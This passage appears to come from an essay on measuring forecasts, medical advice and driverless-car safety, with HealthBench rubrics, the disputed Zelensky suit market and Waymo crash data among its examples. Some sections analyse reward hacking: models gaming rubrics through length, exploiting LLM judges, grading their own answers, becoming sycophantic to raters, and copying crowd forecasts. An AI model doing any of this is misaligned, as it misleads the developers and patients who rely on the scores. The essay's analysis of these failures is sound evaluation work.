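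Leaks can also come from the questions. Suppose a developer collects questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" and keeps only those that have resolved by 2026. Nearly all the answers will be yes, because a no could not be final until 2030. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns of such selection. It also used OpenAI's o3 to find and exclude test questions whose accompanying news stories contained later information.

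When a language model writes the questions from news articles, it may give away the answer in the background text. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has a model compare each part of a question with the answer and rewrite any part that reveals it. Some leaks are still likely to survive any filter. The thesis with the capped reward counts eight genuine leaks, 0.8% of the cases checked. Four were among the 512 questions behind one of its main comparisons. Because the loss on each question is at most 5, those four could shift the average by at most 0.039, much less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the thesis's trained models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

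### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

Every formula above takes the outcome as given, but people sometimes disagree about what happened. On May 22, 2025, Polymarket opened betting on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who usually wore military-style clothes, would wear a suit before July. According to 404 Media, he came to a NATO summit in late June in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. The market's rules required a photograph or video of him in a suit and named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the deciding source, but they didn't define a suit.

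Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, whose votes are weighted by the tokens they commit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit first resolved to yes on July 1 and then, after a dispute, to no. The voters had already ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Critics pointed to news reports that called the June outfit a suit and accused large token holders of manipulating the result. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports $242 million in total trading and a final vote of 93.25% for "no suit", which is a share of tokens rather than of voters.

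A forecaster who expected the jacket and said 95% would have received a Brier score of 0.90, which is close to the worst possible. The forecast was a good prediction of Zelensky's clothes, but the score measured only how well it predicted the vote. A model trained on many such questions would learn to predict how people resolve them. Tim Craig of DL News describes other disputes on Polymarket in 2025, including one over a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the US, which resolved to yes without an official agreement.

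An organiser can drop disputed questions afterwards, as Metaculus did when it compared the bots with the Pros. More precise wording would prevent some disputes. "Will the BBC call his outfit a suit?" is much easier to resolve, but forecasters would then be predicting a broadcaster's choice of words instead of what he wears.

### Questions that resolve too late or never

Some questions are clear but can't be used to score a forecaster now. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance. Nobody can score that forecast for 14 years, and it may still be impossible then because the US doesn't routinely count colds across its population.

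A conditional question can be scored only if its condition is met. "If the Democrats win the next election, will the stock market crash?" gets an answer only if the Democrats win. Even then, nobody observes what the market would have done under the other party, so the outcome alone doesn't show the election's effect. A recession that had already begun, for example, might have caused both the win and the crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Success in tournaments may therefore not carry over to the questions that matter most for policy.

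Until the outcome is known, a forecast can be scored against other people's forecasts. ForecastBench scores each forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. This is a reasonable stopgap, since crowds are fairly accurate and the score is later replaced by one based on the real outcome. But it rewards copying the crowd. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, which was given the market prices, produced forecasts that had a 0.994 correlation with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement from the institute that runs ForecastBench didn't address whether newer systems do the same.

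The method also penalises anyone who knows more than the crowd. If the crowd says 60% and the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who correctly says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04, while one who copies the crowd gets none. If the question never resolves, there is no outcome to correct these scores.

Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together, so they need neither an outcome nor a crowd forecast. The chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, and something can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040. ForecastBench's original question sets allowed such checks because they paired questions and required a probability for every combination of outcomes. For example, the probabilities of a record stock market high and a recession both happening, neither happening, and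 each happening without the other must sum to 1.

If forecasts are inconsistent, we know they could be better even if we never learn the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. One of the two will happen, so the Brier scores will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% would improve the total to 0.50 whichever one happens. Telling the Future notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability.

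Passing the checks proves much less, because they compare forecasts only with each other, and many incompatible sets of forecasts can pass. For example, a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain in the Sahara tomorrow and a 10% chance of no rain would pass, though the forecast is almost certainly wrong. The checks are also a poor training target on their own, because a system rewarded only for making the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100% could answer 50% to everything.

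### Would people's ratings do as well?

Developers could also ask people which of two forecasts or explanations seems better, and train a reward model on their choices. The tournaments score probabilities against outcomes, so they provide no direct evidence on whether such ratings track accuracy. ForecastBench has released explanations from people and models along with their accuracy, so researchers could have raters judge the explanations and compare the ratings with the accuracy data.

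Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that people can rate forecasts well before the outcome is known. On ForecastBench, the public's median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in about a year as models overtook it, so most raters would be judging forecasters better than themselves. They would also struggle to check the research. For one Metaculus question, an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and a rater who doesn't know the language could judge only how convincing the explanation sounded. Before the event, raters would mainly compare a forecast with their own opinion, so training on their ratings could encourage a model to agree with people (sycophancy).

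Past scores seem to identify good forecasters. Metaculus picked the ten bots that scored best on one set of questions, and as a team they did far better on a different set than all the bots combined. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. So when a question will never resolve, a forecaster's record on similar resolved questions is probably a better guide than how persuasive the explanation is. That record is a less certain guide for forecasts decades ahead, because competent AI forecasters are too new to have been tested over even a few years.

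## Medical advice: physicians' rubrics and patients' outcomes

Medical advice is harder to score than a forecast, which can be checked once the event has happened. Patients get better or worse for many reasons, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done with different advice. Developers therefore usually ask doctors to write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for what a good answer should contain, and score answers against it.

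### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known set of medical rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it and that it has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. OpenAI simulated these realistic conversations using AI and people who deliberately tried to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation ends with a message that the model under test must answer.

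Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and, as HLTH (2025) explains, weighted them by importance. A criterion can be worth up to 10 points, or carry a penalty if it describes something harmful. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is

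(points for all the criteria met, including penalties) / (total of the positive points).

Suppose a user writes that her father's speech was slurred for ten minutes, that he now seems fine, and that she wonders whether to wait until Monday to call his doctor. A rubric might have three criteria:

- tells her to get him emergency care now (+10)
- explains that he may have had a "mini-stroke" (+5)
- says that waiting is safe because the symptoms have gone (−8)

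The positive points add up to 15. An answer that meets the first two criteria and avoids the third scores 15/15, or 1. One that explains mini-strokes but advises waiting scores (5 − 8)/15 = −0.2. One that recommends emergency care and mentions a mini-stroke, but then adds that waiting is safe if he feels well, scores (10 + 5 − 8)/15 = 0.47, although the family might well follow the dangerous advice to wait.

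The benchmark's overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1 only after averaging. If a model got the three scores above on three different conversations, its average would be 0.42. Raising the negative score to 0 before averaging would increase this to 0.49 and hide part of the harm. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical AI, confirms that HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, clips only the final average.

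When a rubric adds up points, an answer's good features can make up for a dangerous one. *ClinConsensus* instead gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number of its 30 criteria, a threshold that physicians helped set. This prevents a thin answer from earning partial credit, but a long answer with one fatal mistake could still pass. To prevent that, failing a safety-critical criterion would have to fail the whole answer.

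### How far physicians agree

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against physicians' decisions on whether answers met particular criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

The percentage of matching decisions can be a misleading measure of agreement. If a doctor judges that 80 of 100 criteria are met, a useless grader that always answers "met" would agree with the doctor 80% of the time. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* therefore uses macro F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" decisions separately and averages the two scores. The useless grader would get 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44, which is below the 0.5 that the paper gives for random guessing.

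Matching the level of agreement between physicians may also be a low bar:

- In an emergency-medicine benchmark described in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), physicians gave exactly the same rating for the final diagnosis 52.6% of the time.
- In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, physicians agreed with each other on 55.9% of answers, while language models agreed with each other on 76.8%.
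- In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The heart-risk classes come from the European Society of Cardiology, so a doctor who departs from the reference has probably misapplied the system. But two careful doctors can disagree about the ethics questions without either making a mistake. A rubric has to handle both, and a single list of weights cannot show which criteria are settled medicine and which are one physician's view. OpenAI addressed part of this problem with HealthBench Consensus, a subset with 34 criteria that several physicians validated.

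Raters' agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion also does not show that the criterion is good. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of kidney-disease prescribing, makes this point about its own results. One researcher wrote the standard and a second rater applied it, so their agreement shows only that two people could apply the same rules consistently.

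### Current scores

The Decoder reports that when OpenAI released HealthBench, unedited answers from its models GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than answers written by physicians. Physicians had been able to improve the answers of older models, from September 2024, by editing them.

HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores from its 2026 launch. On a scale from 0 to 100, the clinicians' version of ChatGPT scored 59.0, the underlying model GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

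Newer models score higher. *InclusionMed* tested 22 models in November 2026 and published HealthBench Professional results by type of work for ten of them. GPT-6 Astra's lowest result was 61.4, for research and teaching, so its overall score must be at least that high. It scored 67.7 on assessment and diagnosis and 63.3 on treatment planning. Across the ten models, the median was 69.1 for communication with patients but 47.0 for medical calculations. Results for safety and ethics varied most, from 21.0 to 62.5.

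A model can score higher than the physicians without being a better doctor, because the rubrics reward stating things explicitly, and an experienced doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. GPT-5.4 is also the benchmark's official grader, so at launch it graded its own answers. Physicians wrote the criteria, which limits how far a grader can favour its own answers, but the grader still has to interpret those criteria.

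*InclusionMed* left the original HealthBench out of its index because the benchmark no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* tested eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much weaker Grok 4.3, and their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. It also excludes benchmarks on which models have reached the maximum score, but they had not done so on HealthBench. Since the same models differ widely on other medical tasks, the rubrics probably miss some real differences between them.

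### From a test to a reward

A rubric can also supply the reward in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but a medical question may have many acceptable answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the program's check with a rubric for each question.

A language model writes a rubric for each training question, guided by a reference answer. The model in training then writes several answers to the question, and a second language model, the judge, scores them against the rubric. These scores are the reward. The judge can either score each criterion separately, with a formula adding up the results, or give one rating based on the whole rubric.

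In the main baseline, the judge rates each answer during training on a numerical scale without a rubric. The best rubric method improved on this by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. These gains are relative, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.39 on HealthBench would count as 30%, not 9 percentage points. Rubrics also made the results depend less on the size of the judge, probably because deciding whether an answer recommends emergency care is easier than rating its overall quality.

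The GPQA-Diamond result is useful evidence because the test has an answer key, so a model cannot raise its score just by writing in a way that a judge likes. The larger medical gain is weaker evidence because HealthBench also relies on a language model to apply a rubric. Medical tests with answer keys can provide a separate check. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a later method that trains on rubrics combined from several sources, includes medical multiple-choice tests alongside the harder part of HealthBench.

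Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to write their rubrics because physicians could hardly write one for every training question. This saves money but loses some expertise. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%.

### A metric made from expert opinion

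A rubric score is an operational metric because a fixed procedure defines it. Anyone with access to the criteria, weights, formula and grader can repeat the test. The grader is part of the definition, so replacing GPT-4.1 with another model creates a slightly different metric even if the physicians' criteria stay the same.

A rubric records expert preferences. In the example, a physician chose to award 10 points for emergency care and 5 for an explanation. No measurement established those values, and another physician might have given the explanation 2. A reward model also represents preferences, but nobody can read off what it rewards. With a rubric, a physician can point to the line they disagree with.

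Developers can also ask physicians which answers they prefer. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 US physicians compared AI answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system had written each answer. They judged accuracy, usefulness and the quality of the sources. Physicians making such comparisons can notice a fault that nobody listed in advance. But each new model needs a new round of comparisons by physicians, whereas HealthBench can score it immediately.

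Writing preferences down helps only if the wording is clear. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research on educational assessment, which found that vague criteria lead raters to interpret a rubric differently from one another or fall back on their overall impression. "Gives appropriate safety advice" leaves far more to the grader's judgement than "tells her to get him emergency care now".

### How models can game a rubric

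The most obvious way to gain points is to write more. A long answer can mention every plausible diagnosis and precaution, and some will match the criteria. The extra text doesn't lower the score unless the rubric penalises irrelevant material. However, it may make a worried patient miss the one instruction that matters.

HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length. *InclusionMed*'s results suggest that this adjustment can have a large effect. Without it, Qwen3.8 Max passed 74.7% of the weighted criteria on completeness and GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9%. With it, Qwen trailed Astra by 20 to 47 points in each of the six medical specialties reported. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Qwen was also about 10 points behind on criteria for medical accuracy. A model trained on length-adjusted scores might learn to leave out a necessary warning to save words.

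A model may also exploit the judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that training leads a model to produce text increasingly unlike the examples a reward model learned from, and that small changes in wording can shift a reward substantially. A judge with a rubric is still a language model and may have similar weaknesses. For example, judges have accepted wrong mathematics answers that opened with a promise to reason step by step.

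Using the same model in more than one role makes this worse. The rubric survey describes an experiment in which a model gave inflated scores when it graded answers against rubrics it had written. A developer can reduce the risk by having experts write the rubric and a different model apply it. The developer can also have physicians compare some of the trained model's answers blind. If rubric scores keep rising after physicians stop seeing improvement, the model has probably begun to optimise for the rubric's gaps.

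None of these checks shows whether patients benefit.

### What happens to patients

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest studies of AI advice in ordinary care, conducted at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians there used AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model. The tool reviewed their notes and decisions during a visit and alerted them to possible errors, but the clinician made the final decision. OpenAI took part in the study.

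The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so if 20 of every 100 visits had contained a treatment error, the tool would have prevented between two and three of them.

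The effect on patients was unclear. When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers had judged written records, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may reflect better documentation. The tool could have improved care as well.

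Randomised trials have often relied on expert judgement too. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a trial in which heart specialists compared assessments of complex cases. They preferred those by cardiologists with AI help 46.7% of the time and those by cardiologists alone 32.7%. In an earlier trial, access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored higher than they did.

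Members of the public can also fail to benefit from a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a language model or their usual sources. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A benchmark that scores only the model's text doesn't measure what users forget to mention or what they do with the reply. HealthBench partly addresses the first problem by rewarding models that ask for missing information. In *InclusionMed*'s tests, seven of the ten leading models scored lowest on this type of criterion.

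### Why outcomes rarely serve as a target

People ultimately care about patient outcomes, but outcomes have three drawbacks as a training target. One is that they are often slow. An infection may clear up in a week, but advice about blood pressure is meant to prevent a stroke that might happen in 20 years.

Patients' outcomes are also noisy, because most patients recover whatever advice they receive. If the true rates of non-recovery were 4.3% without AI and 3.8% with it, a simple trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Penda's study had fewer than 40,000 visits in total. A trial that assigns clinicians instead of patients generally needs even more patients, because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

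Finally, they are confounded, meaning that something other than the advice may explain the difference between groups. Suppose 10% of patients with difficult problems and 2% of patients with simple ones fail to recover, and AI advice cuts both rates by a fifth. If doctors consult the AI mainly about difficult problems, its patients may still do worse:

| | Difficult cases | Failure rate, difficult | Failure rate, simple | Overall failure rate |
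|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 80% of patients | 8% | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Without AI | 20% of patients | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |

A system trained on the overall rates would learn that useful advice was harmful. Randomly assigning patients or doctors solves this problem, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other problems that are particularly common in trials of AI. People in the control group may use a chatbot anyway, and the developer may update the model before the trial ends.

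Training also requires scores for many answers to the same question, including bad ones, while a patient can follow only one course of treatment. Doctors cannot ethically give patients poor advice to find out how much harm it does. Outcomes are therefore better suited to checking a finished system and testing whether answers with higher rubric scores lead to better health.

### When cost stood in for need

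The bill is one measurement that hospitals get quickly and with little error. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines what happened when an algorithm used cost as a proxy for health need.

US hospitals used the commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as additional nursing support and appointments. It ranked patients by how much it predicted their care would cost in the coming year, and automatically identified those at or above the 97th percentile for the programme. Ranking by predicted cost was reasonable, since sick people generally need more care and care costs money.

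The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking it against its official target would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

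The bias came from using cost as the target, not from race, which the algorithm did not use as an input. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending, and the hospital treated it as a sign of lower need. The cost measurement was accurate, but it had poor construct validity as a measure of need.

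Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions on the same patients with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers did not impose a group fairness criterion, such as a required share of Black patients.

They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

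The study's better-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients in the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase estimates how far the original selection was from one based on chronic conditions, and is not the result of retraining the algorithm.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for health. Doctors have to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so people who rarely see a doctor can look healthier than they are. Some of the unequal access to care that distorted cost could also distort the new target. A hospital could check for this by examining a random sample of patients, including some with low scores, and comparing their health with their records.

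## Driving: a safety formula and counted crashes

Crashes are easier to count than recoveries from illness, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies with driverless cars to report them. Engineers have also written a formal rule for safe driving, and companies have used a simpler operational metric, how often a human had to take over from the car. Driving therefore has a formal specification, an operational metric and a verified measurement to compare.

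### A formula for following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot always avoid being hit. RSS formalises five rules, including one against cutting in recklessly. The simplest is not to hit the car in front.

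The rule for following distance assumes the worst within stated limits. The front car brakes hard without warning, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*f*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here

- *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- *t* is the rear car's response time,
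- *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time,
- *b* is the least braking it then applies, and
- *f* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the rear car accelerates at *a* = 3 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, and the front car brakes at *f* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe distance falls to about 24 m.

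The proof that this prevents collisions starts from the fact that cars at a safe distance can't be touching. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has to respond, and the formula leaves just enough room for it to stop. Once stopped, it may not move again until the distance is safe, and then the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that cars obeying this rule do not collide in a model of straight-line driving.

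The proof works equally well for 43 m and 24 m, so it cannot show which distance is right. Someone has to decide the minimum braking to assume for the rear car, perhaps on a wet road. The longer distance is safer, but with cars 5 m long, a lane would carry about 1,500 cars an hour instead of 2,500. The front car's braking is also an assumption. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 24 m gap is about 5 m too short. If it could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 49 m, even with the stronger braking assumed for the rear car.

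Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a society accepts. In RSS, whoever sets the parameters makes that judgement. This makes the dispute more precise, since engineers can measure how hard cars brake and a regulator can publish the values it chooses. Specifying safety for AI in general would involve many more such choices.

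Not causing a crash is also a narrower goal than avoiding one. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of early reports from California, found that the autonomous car was at fault in only one of twelve accidents. In most of the rest, the other driver seems to have expected the car to behave differently, which can happen even when the car follows a sensible rule.

### Counting interventions

When test cars still had a safety driver, companies often cited the disengagement rate, the number of times per mile the driver had to take over. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so companies can collect data on them quickly.

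But the disengagement rate depends heavily on where a company tests. Suppose one company has ten disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and another has ten in 10,000 miles in a city centre. The first company's rate is a tenth of the second's, though its car might do worse than the second's in the city. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near misses predict crashes in the rare, difficult situations that matter most.

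The disengagement rate also depends on the safety driver. A company could lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Developers can analyse an incident afterwards to estimate whether the car would have crashed, as Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, but nobody observes what would have happened. A developer that used disengagements as a target could therefore lower the rate in several ways without improving the car.

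### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Crashes measure harm more directly, but fatal ones are rare. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, a rate of *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A car with exactly this rate would complete *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, *n* must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

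*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance, assuming no deaths. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers would take even longer, with about 11 billion miles needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference if its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs.

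Less severe harm is much easier to study. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the required injury-free distance falls to 3.9 million miles. Demonstrating a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles.

These calculations assume the car stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing one line of the planning software could introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count should start again. They also doubt that simulated miles can replace road miles. A simulator may predict one driving program's crash rate accurately, but a new program might confuse human drivers by doing something odd, and the simulator may not represent their reaction. Training a program in that simulator could even encourage the odd behaviour, because nothing would penalise it.

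Passengers' ratings would not solve the problem either, because they would mostly reflect comfort. Almost every ride ends safely, so a passenger has no way to tell if one company's cars are ten times deadlier than another's.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven far enough to allow a useful comparison of its injury rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into eleven types. Human Progress lists the study's reductions in injury crashes against the human benchmarks: 96% at intersections, 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 93% for single-vehicle crashes.

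*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles. The table gives its results.

| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate compared with the human baseline | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

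The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only surface streets, where Waymo drove, and gives more weight to the places and times at which Waymo drives most, such as dense districts late at night, when human drivers crash more often. Human drivers at those places and times would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the overall population. Compared with the overall population, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to between 69% and 75%.

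Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. Its safety page, which covers 220.6 million miles to March 2026, uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police. With this correction, the page gives 3.91 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.71 for Waymo, again an 82% reduction. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.7 and the reduction about 73%. The company's choices therefore affect the size of its advantage, but it would still have an advantage without these two adjustments.

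Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 expected at the human rate, and 73 rear-end crashes, compared with 139 expected.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. According to Carrier Management (2026), its researchers judged 22% of the 736 crashes reported by driverless-car companies to be serious enough for a police report, and could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

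The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the reduction may vary because cities differ in which crashes they count as police-reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate across the study, that distance would produce about two crashes, too few to support a conclusion.

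Judging which crashes the police would have recorded is uncertain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard to the companies' written accounts. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified 20 as not reportable, and none of those 20 accounts mentioned the airbag. IIHS may have missed some crashes because of similar omissions. Still, Waymo's true rate would match the human one only if IIHS had missed more than two thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes.

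Jang identifies a more serious problem with counting injuries, which is that many driverless cars crash with nobody inside to be hurt. The car was empty in 87 of the 167 driverless crashes in the comparison. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when only crashes with an occupied car are counted. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between the driverless and human injury rates. The people who would have been inside do avoid injury, but that is not evidence of better driving. Airbag deployments should depend less on whether anyone is in the car.

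Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so the study is only partly independent, but the claims came from people outside both companies.

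### The school buses in Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported in December 2025 that the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says a software fault contributed to such incidents, in which the cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on.

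Waymo updated the software on November 17, but the district reported another violation on December 1. In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary federal investigation report, describes another case on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the issue.

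The illegal pass on January 12 caused no crash, so it doesn't count toward Waymo's crash rate. It might take years for such a pass to injure a child, and even then the injury would barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles. The following-distance formula would not have revealed the fault either, because a car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle and still pass a bus illegally. Crash counts also leave out obstruction, such as when many Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut in December 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

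Waymo believes its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers often break this law. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, and School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin that school year, mostly by human drivers. But these totals don't show who is safer, because human drivers meet far more buses. A fair comparison would need the share of encounters with a stopped bus that ended in a violation. Cameras on the buses already record violations, so only the number of encounters is missing.

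### How safe is safe enough?

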